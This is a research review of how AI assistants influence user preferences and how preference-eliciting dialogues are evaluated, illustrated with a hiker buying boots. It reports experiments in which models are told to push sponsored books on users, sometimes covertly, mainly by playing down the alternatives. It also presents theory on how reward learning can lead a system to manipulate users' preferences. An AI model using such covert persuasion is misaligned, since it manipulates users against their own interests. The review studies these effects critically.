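People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts in attitude were small, with a *d* of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Haste explains only part of the effect on the writing. Only 11.5% of people's sentences came entirely from the assistant, and those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still tended to favour its side. Few noticed the slant, and even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

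GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the finding has held up. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Mor Naaman, one of Jakesch's co-authors, and his team describe two further experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and votes for people with felony convictions. Attitudes moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and people who accepted none of the suggestions moved too.

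The same arguments had less effect when people read them as ordinary text. This suggests that reading an idea has some influence, and that working it into one's own sentence adds to it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) also reports an effect from reading alone. People who saw a one-sided AI summary above or among their search results moved towards its position on four public issues, and they moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

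Opinions about the death penalty differ from preferences about boots, and most people have already heard arguments about the death penalty. A hiker typing "I'm looking for boots that are" has probably heard much less about tread, and may have even less reason to resist the suggestion "lightweight and waterproof".

### Assistants that promote products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on purchases. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the rest. People choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

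| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The persuasion instruction more than doubled the share of sponsored choices, and the five models did not differ reliably in how well they followed it.

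The models persuaded readers partly by praising the sponsored books, but the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice differed from the others more in how the model described the alternatives. It added warnings and reservations about them, or gave them only a flat line or two. The models rarely made things up. Because they chose their own tactics, this is a correlation, and some readers may have been both easier to persuade and more likely to prompt these tactics.

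Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced genuine conviction, which seems too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so a reader who preferred $1 to the book can't have wanted it much. If most people were nearly indifferent among the books, they would keep a sponsored one as often as any other, whether or not the assistant had convinced them.

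Nobody knows how often this happens outside experiments. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) looked for evidence in 317 real conversations from a company's database and found 67 about a purchase. The assistant never advised the user to give up or postpone buying that kind of thing. But only 18 of the 67 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and the records don't show what anyone bought.

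### Why a system might learn to influence people

An assistant can have an incentive to steer users even without a sponsor. If its developers reward it for satisfying users, it can earn that reward by finding out what users want, or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this by letting the reward depend on the user's state of mind. They write R_θ(s, a, s′) for how a user in state of mind θ rates action a, which takes the world from situation s to s′. Here θ includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the situation. If users rate every step as they feel at the time, the system's total reward is

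Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where t numbers the steps. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob rates the first at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. By the third step the total is positive, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version for a simple setting with two states of mind and no way back from the second. If the user's long-run average rating would be higher in the second state, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. Planning over a shorter period is not a reliable cure, because some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does.

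The hiker's case can have the same structure but be much milder. Suppose the assistant can either compare light and heavy boots fairly or praise only the heavy ones, and the shop happens to have an excellent heavy pair. The ratings, out of 10, are illustrative.

| What happens | Rating by a hiker who heard the fair comparison | Rating by a hiker who heard only the praise |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant, hiker buys an ordinary light pair | 5 | 3 |
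| Fair comparison, hiker buys a better light pair | 6 | 4 |
| Praise for heavy boots, hiker buys the heavy pair | 3 | 9 |

The hiker rates the result 6 after the fair comparison and 9 after the praise. A system that learns from final ratings will therefore choose the praise, although the hiker who heard the fair comparison would give the heavy pair only 3. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this case, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Their results describe the best-scoring behaviour, which a real model may never learn in training. A model certainly can't learn it if it trains only with simulated users whose underlying wishes are fixed, as DiscoverLLM's are, but one that keeps learning from real customers could.

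Changing whose rating counts doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules. One uses the user's initial preferences, but this can lock in views the person would have outgrown, and a hiker who has never heard of lugs has no initial preference to use. Another rule allows only behaviour that the user would rate at least as highly as having no assistant, in every state of mind they could reach. In the table, this rule permits the fair comparison (6 against 5, and 4 against 3) and forbids the praise (3 against 5). But if the assistant found a still lighter pair that rated 7 and 2, the rule would forbid that too, because the converted hiker would prefer the ordinary pair, even though only a sales pitch could produce that preference. In several of Carroll and colleagues' own examples, the rule leaves the system with nothing it may do.

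### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the position that influence is unavoidable and try to set limits on it. Under their proposal, *constructive alignment*, a system pursues its best estimate of the user's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not set the user's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- The user should endorse what happened when looking back on it, a standard they call *reflective endorsement*.
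- It should not shift the user's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make the user's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep the user's options open.

The limit on shifting preferences applies to the gap between the user's expected preferences at each step and what they would have been under some baseline, such as no assistant or a human adviser. Neither the gap at any one step nor the total over time may exceed a set amount.

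Reflective endorsement has the most intuitive appeal but is the easiest to defeat. Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences the user holds at the end, which the assistant may have produced. For example, the hiker who bought the heavy boots gives them an endorsement rating of 9.

The limit on influence could fill that gap, but it measures only how far a preference moved, not what moved it. Suppose a hiker left alone would have a 50% chance of wanting deep lugs. A fair explanation of a muddy route might raise this to 80%, and so might a one-sided pitch, so both would count as the same amount of influence. The rule about factual beliefs separates them only if the pitch leaves the hiker with a false belief, and the models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment could usually persuade people without inventing anything.

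Keeping options open seems more useful for the hiker, because an assistant can do it without measuring preferences. The assistant can favour a shop that takes returns, or wait to pay until the hiker has walked around the house in both pairs.

Kanwal and Tran admit that they leave the baseline, the measures and the limits for others to choose, and they report no experiments. They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which is sensible. Someone buying boots once needs less protection than someone who talks to the same assistant every day.

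### Second looks, contrasts and disclosure

Reflective endorsement would be a stronger test if the user knew how the assistant had influenced them. Salvi and colleagues came close to trying this. After participants had chosen between the book and the dollar, the researchers told them the experiment's purpose and which books were sponsored, then let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three conditions with persuasion. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so the drop equals roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

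Some of the drop probably reflects annoyance at the experiment, because the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chat assistant had described every book neutrally. Participants could also only swap their book for cash, and they had to decide minutes after choosing it. It would be better to let them reconsider a few days later, with the books that the assistant had played down among the options.

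Some indirect evidence supports showing users contrasting options. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their intent, the models described the unsponsored books more fully and less dismissively, and the share of sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Differences in tactics and language statistically accounted for over 90% of that fall. Query theory also supports showing contrasts, since framing effects weaken when people are led to consider their reasons in the less usual order. However, 40.7% is still about twice the rate expected by chance, and fewer people noticed the steering, so contrasting options offer limited protection when a persuader arranges them.

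Disclosure has the weakest record. Warnings and "Sponsored" labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 1 point to a reduction of about 12). Labels may therefore help a little, but they can't undo most of an effect this large. Naaman's team found that warning people about a biased writing assistant, before or after they used it, did not reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot that told them they had done nothing wrong. Warning labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not make it less persuasive.

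People are still entitled to know that a shop is paying their assistant, if only so that they can use a different one. But a hiker who knows that an assistant favours heavy boots still doesn't know how it would have described the light ones fairly. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals altogether. They didn't test this directly, but their neutral chat assistant, which listed sponsored books first but wasn't told to persuade, had far less effect than the persuasive one.

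### No neutral way to ask

A designer might object that all of this is impossible, because an assistant has to mention one boot first and describe it in some words. If it says nothing about lugs, the hiker will get whatever tread the shop lists first. Kanwal and Tran agree that systems which structure an interaction are "never neutral".

The reply is right, so nobody can fault an assistant merely for influencing the user. But that doesn't excuse every amount of influence, or influence for any purpose. The lack of a neutral order doesn't justify choosing the order that sells the most expensive boots. The amount of influence can also vary widely. Salvi and colleagues tested a chat assistant that had no instruction to persuade but still wasn't neutral, because it listed sponsored books first. With that assistant, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the researchers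 told the model to persuade and did not ask it to hide this.

An assistant that can't be neutral can at least choose at random which sole to describe first, give both about the same space, and select neither in advance. Before a purchase that is expensive or can't be returned, it can repeat the comparison in the opposite order. A hiker who gives the same answer both times has a preference that doesn't depend on the order. If the answer changes, the assistant should say so and suggest a pair the shop will take back.

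## Measuring whether the dialogue helped

A researcher can check whether an assistant recorded the hiker's budget correctly. But the hiker had no preference about tread when the conversation began, so researchers have to find another standard for judging that preference, such as the hiker's later choices or a goal written for a simulated user.

### Six measures applied to one conversation

Suppose a researcher interviews the hiker before the conversation and writes down four preferences: up to $150, waterproof, light and not leather. The assistant then asks three questions in four minutes and learns about the budget and the waterproofing. It shows two high leather boots and explains that deep lugs grip well in mud, but doesn't mention how they feel on hard track. The hiker asks for a high collar, deep lugs and "brown, I guess", buys a heavy pair for $140, and rates the conversation 9 out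 of 10.

Right after the dialogue, the hiker makes ten choices, each between two boots, and the assistant predicts nine of them. A week later, the hiker tries on every boot in a shop while someone explains the pros and cons of each sole, and prefers a lighter pair with shallow lugs.

| Measure | Result | What it assumes | What it misses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of later choices | 9 out of 10 | Later choices show what the hiker wants | The assistant's one-sided account produced the liking for deep lugs |
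| Preferences voiced | 5 | Every stated preference is real | "Brown, I guess" counts as much as the budget |
| Decision accuracy | Wrong pair | A full review leads to the best choice | The review may have influenced the hiker too |
| Share of a hidden goal uncovered | 2 out of 4 | The whole goal existed beforehand | Tread was never on the list |
| Satisfaction | 9 out of 10 | People can tell whether the assistant helped | The hiker hadn't yet compared the boots with others |
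| Time and questions | 4 minutes, 3 questions | Less effort is better for the same result | Buying a pair at random would take even less |

Four of these results look good, one is middling and one is bad. Decision accuracy deserves the most weight, because the hiker had worn the alternatives and heard both sides. It also takes the most effort to measure. The students in the FlatFinder study could review all 100 flats, but nobody can review a catalogue of 30,000 items. If the hiker chooses a pair they like almost as much as the best one, decision accuracy still counts the choice as a complete failure.

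When users have preferences they haven't stated, measuring the share that the dialogue uncovers works well, because the results can fairly be checked against a list made beforehand. When users haven't yet formed a preference, researchers need to test whether the one they arrive at stays the same after a balanced comparison and some use of the product. Satisfaction ratings can't replace this test, because people are often poor judges of which method serves them better.

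### CoShop

Saracay and colleagues built the CoShop benchmark on their CoPref model. The assistant has to find each simulated shopper's target product and leave the shopper able to recognise it from the features they have learned about.

CoShop covers clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, with 100 shoppers for each. Every shopper is based on a real person's history, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five.

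| | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the catalogue | 37,570 | 26,637 | 39,050 |
| Features that apply to the target (average) | 36.7 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Features the shopper can judge at the start (average) | 3.9 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

Each test has four stages:

1. The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items.
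2. It searches more thoroughly, retrieving up to 250 items.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The shopper picks one, using only the report and the features they can now judge.

*Team accuracy* is how often the shopper picks the target. Saracay and colleagues tested five models:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
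| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. No model scored above 56% in any domain when talking with CoPref shoppers. Much of the difficulty comes from features the shopper is unfamiliar with. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% with CoPref shoppers.

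GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, had the best average. It typically used all five turns, and shoppers could judge more features after talking to it than after talking to any other model. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and put more effort into searching. It used one in five of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said.

Saracay and colleagues identify two causes of failure. First, the reports left out features or got them wrong. When the researchers replaced them with complete descriptions of the same items, accuracy rose a little with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini and a lot with gpt-oss-120b. Second, shoppers still knew too little about their own preferences. After the dialogue, they could judge no more than 54% of the relevant features on average with any model in any domain. Accuracy rose further when the researchers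 gave shoppers all their preferences just before they chose.

The second cause seems much more important, because it also makes the search worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's five recommendations included the target in only about 32% of conversations on average. In the other two thirds, even a perfectly written report would have failed.

During the conversation, assistants often showed an item and described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers substituted descriptions that covered every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Giving assistants the shopper's past ratings lowered scores in all three domains for both models tested this way.

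Some of CoShop's difficulty is artificial. CoShop sorts features by purchase history and treats those a person rarely chose as needing a technical explanation. So all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author. None of the simulated clothes shoppers can say whether they want something waterproof until they have seen an example, although most hikers could answer that immediately. The program that reads the assistant's messages also identified questions correctly only 74% of the time, so some good questions may have received no credit. A shopper who picks an equally good sweater still fails, because only the target item counts as a success.

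Newer models have replaced the five in these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. In the tests of interruption budgets, GPT-6 Astra gained far more from each question than GPT-4.1 did, which suggests that newer models ask better questions. But the simulated users in those tests knew the answers, so the improvement may not carry over to shoppers who need an explanation first.

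### How closely simulated users resemble people

The simplest way to build a simulated user is to give a language model a goal and some background facts, then tell it to play a person who wants help. CoShop adds a record of what the user understands so far. Another approach is to add a profile of a real person.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested user profiles against 909 conversations between people and nine language models. People got help with mathematics problems in half of the conversations and wrote documents such as emails and blog posts in the rest. GPT-4o then played the user, with or without a profile that covered traits such as message length, how the person gave feedback and what they already knew.

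Without a profile, the simulated users wrote far too much. In mathematics, their messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 24 for simulated users with a profile and 16 for people. Profiles also made the simulations more useful for comparing assistants. Dou and colleagues measured how closely ratings from simulated conversations followed people's ratings, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. Simulation with profiles cost less than 3% as much as testing with people.

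These profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce, so it had information that wouldn't be available for a new user. The writers had also answered at least six planning questions before they started using the assistant. Many had probably formed much of their goal by then, so the result is less relevant to people who start without one.

When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their own ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases. A satisfaction score from a handful of users is therefore weak evidence about an assistant.

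In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks that normally use a simulated one. They compared these people with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

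The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to supply names and order numbers early, and rarely complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Short messages made up 1% of GPT-4o's messages and 29% of people's. Language models also gave the agent higher ratings than people did. Telling one simulator to act more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

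GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, in 14.6% of messages compared with 7.3%. But someone can sound unsure and still have a preference, and the participants were acting out written instructions that told them what to want. The comparison therefore can't show how well a simulator imitates someone who doesn't know what they want.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that simulated the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an assistant tuned on these simulators may serve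 those users less well.

### Testing the tests

A user simulator can score well on realism and still be useless for judging an assistant. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, forgetting requirements or favouring one agent. They then tested whether each existing evaluation scored the faulty users lower than normal ones from the same sessions.

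Four earlier sets of measures caught six, six, five and none of the faults. None of the four caught favouritism. The researchers' own set caught all ten, combining three checks:

- whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a trusted ranking
- whether they behave like real users as a group
- whether each one keeps to the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose both the faults and the measures, and counted a fault as caught if any one measure fell reliably. Their group-level measures did not detect when simulated users stopped too early, because normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting them off made their behaviour look more realistic. None of the six simulators the researchers compared came first on all three checks.

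The third check is also awkward for users who are forming a goal, because a simulated user loses points for replacing the original goal. This makes sense for someone who asked for a website and shouldn't end up requesting a game. But a simulated hiker who hears about the route and decides to hire boots instead of buying them might also lose points, even though the change is sensible.

### Repairing simulated messages

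Researchers can also correct a simulated user during the conversation. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 2,620 vague requests, each with two follow-ups. In one request, the user asks for the date of a big game without naming the sport or the teams. When asked, the simulated user reveals that the request is about a Lakers basketball game in October.

A language model drafts each of the user's messages, then checks the draft for eleven kinds of fault, such as repeating an earlier message or ignoring what the assistant has just said. If it finds any, it rewrites the message before the assistant sees it.

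Gholami and colleagues tried this on 1,272 drafts, and the model rewrote 42% of them. A separate set of fixed rules found 335 defects in those drafts and 197 in the new versions, a drop of 41.2%. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, the new version won 63.3% of the time. It did best when the draft didn't respond to the assistant, winning 26 of 34 pairs. When the model had flagged a draft as too long, the original won 14 of 19 pairs, probably because shortening it removed something useful.

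The repairs barely changed scores for whole conversations, which rose from 0.862 to 0.871 out of 1. Cleaner messages also aren't necessarily more human-like. After the researchers removed the one-line examples, a language-model judge still gave simulated users a higher realism score (0.77) than users in human-written dialogues (0.61). The conversations differed in length and in the assistant used, but the judge is a poor guide to realism because it rated simulated users as more realistic than people.

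ToolTurns also shows that a smooth conversation is weak evidence that it helped the user. Across nine assistants, the rank correlation between dialogue quality and task success was only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 69.6%, yet it completed all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations.

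### Trials in medicine

Medical researchers have spent decades testing ways to help patients with a similar problem. Someone choosing between surgery and radiotherapy may never have thought about how to weigh side effects against a longer recovery. *Patient decision aids*, such as booklets and websites, explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them.

The latest review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and compares decision aids with usual care.

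| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 |
| Decisional conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 |
| Decisional conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 |
| Regret | 1.2 points lower | 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher |

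*Decisional conflict* is how unsure a person feels about a choice, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If 40 out of 100 patients would otherwise have made a choice that matched their informed values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise that number to 70. The reviewers have moderate confidence in this result, which comes from 21 trials, and high confidence in the other results in the table.

Decision aids also took little extra time. Consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when doctors and patients used the aid together, and were not longer on average when patients used it beforehand.

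Those trials tested whole decision aids, so much of the benefit may have come from the information in them. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) looked at exercises that ask patients what matters to them, the part of a decision aid closest to a dialogue about goals. Depending on the exercise, patients rate or rank features of the treatments, choose between imaginary treatments, or talk to someone.

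These exercises reduced the proportion of people whose choice went against their stated values by four percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) and lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. The two reviews use different measures and trials, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the modest effects suggest the exercises add something to good information but can't replace it. A hiker may gain more from learning what lugs do than from rating how much they matter.

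Open discussion did not produce strong results in these trials, even though patients were talking to people. Witteman and colleagues take this as a sign that unhurried, high-quality conversation is hard to achieve in practice. Developers therefore can't assume conversation will work better than a well-designed form.

### The dispute over matching choices to values

Researchers disagree about how to measure whether a choice matches the patient's values, and some doubt that it can be measured, even though a match seems like the ideal outcome. *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, a report on a decision aid for patients, noted that there were no standard criteria. Only 12 of the 43 trials that Witteman and colleagues collected reported whether choices matched values.

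The exercises that performed best had people rate what matters to them and then used a program to calculate which treatment fits. Witteman and colleagues warn that this result may be partly circular, because the program shows people which option matches their ratings and researchers then score them on whether they chose that option. An assistant could score well in the same way by asking the hiker to rate how much grip matters, saying that deep lugs have the best grip, and checking that the hiker bought them.

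In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) show how much the results of an evaluation depend on the measure. They asked 282 people with experience of other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Everyone read about the treatments. One group did no exercise, another ranked six features, and the third compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments.

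The exercises did not reliably reduce decisional conflict or make people feel clearer about their values. But people who compared treatments chose in line with their values more often than those who did no exercise. Whether the comparisons appear to have worked therefore depends on whether we measure how people felt or how well their choices matched their values.

The match is the less reliable of the two results. The researchers added it after collecting the data and calculated it from one important feature per person. For most people, this was the feature they ranked first, but for those who compared treatments, it was the most influential feature in a statistical model. The apparent improvement may therefore come from a better way of inferring what people valued.

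Using one feature also penalises reasonable compromises. If the hiker ranks ankle support first but buys low shoes because every high boot costs $300, the choice counts as a mismatch. And if an assistant has shaped both the hiker's stated values and the purchase, a perfect match shows only that the two are consistent.

Measuring regret offers a check on this, but the timing matters. In one trial that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, an exercise reduced regret only after a year. They recommend measuring decisional conflict before the choice, the choice itself, its match with the person's values, and regret after a long enough delay. Even then, a hiker who never learns about shallow lugs may not regret the choice. In *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, a summary of the Cochrane review, Jordan (2024) points out that none of the trials measured whether patients went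 on to have the health outcomes they preferred.

### A study that would combine these strengths

Researchers could test an assistant with people who are about to buy boots for a trip they have already booked, using their own money. Beforehand, each person would answer one open question about what they want. A long questionnaire could start them thinking about tread before the assistant does. The researchers would then assign people at random to three groups:

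- **Act at once.** The assistant buys its best guess from the first message.
- **Ask only.** It can ask clarifying questions before buying.
- **Full dialogue.** It can also show examples and explain features, describing the options in random order.

Everyone could return items for free. The first group is essential because an assistant that guesses and lets people return things may be good enough. DiscoverLLM's user study and Dou and colleagues' benchmark compared assistants only with one another, so neither could show whether a conversation was worth having.

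A week after delivery, half of each group would try their boots beside several contrasting pairs. Someone who doesn't know which assistant each participant used would explain the differences, and participants could swap for free. The main outcome would be how many people swap. This restores the advantage of decision accuracy without making anyone try on every pair in the shop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with swap rates of 30% and 20%, the researchers would need about 290 people per group in this half, or roughly 1,750 people in the whole study.

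The other half would keep their boots without a comparison, since seeing the alternatives could cause regret. After the trip and again six months later, they would say whether they would make the same choice again and how often they had worn the boots. The researchers would also record satisfaction, time and the number of questions for everyone, to find out which of these easily collected measures predict swaps and regret.

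They could also run simulated hikers through the same three assistants. If the simulations ranked the assistants the same way as the real purchases did, developers would have some reason to test small changes on simulated hikers, with occasional checks on new buyers.

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether adding examples and explanations to the questions helps. If people in the third group were more satisfied but swapped their boots just as often, the extra conversation would have been pleasant without leading to better choices of boots. If the group whose assistant acted at once had no more swaps or regret than the others, a good returns policy would be a cheaper way to help.
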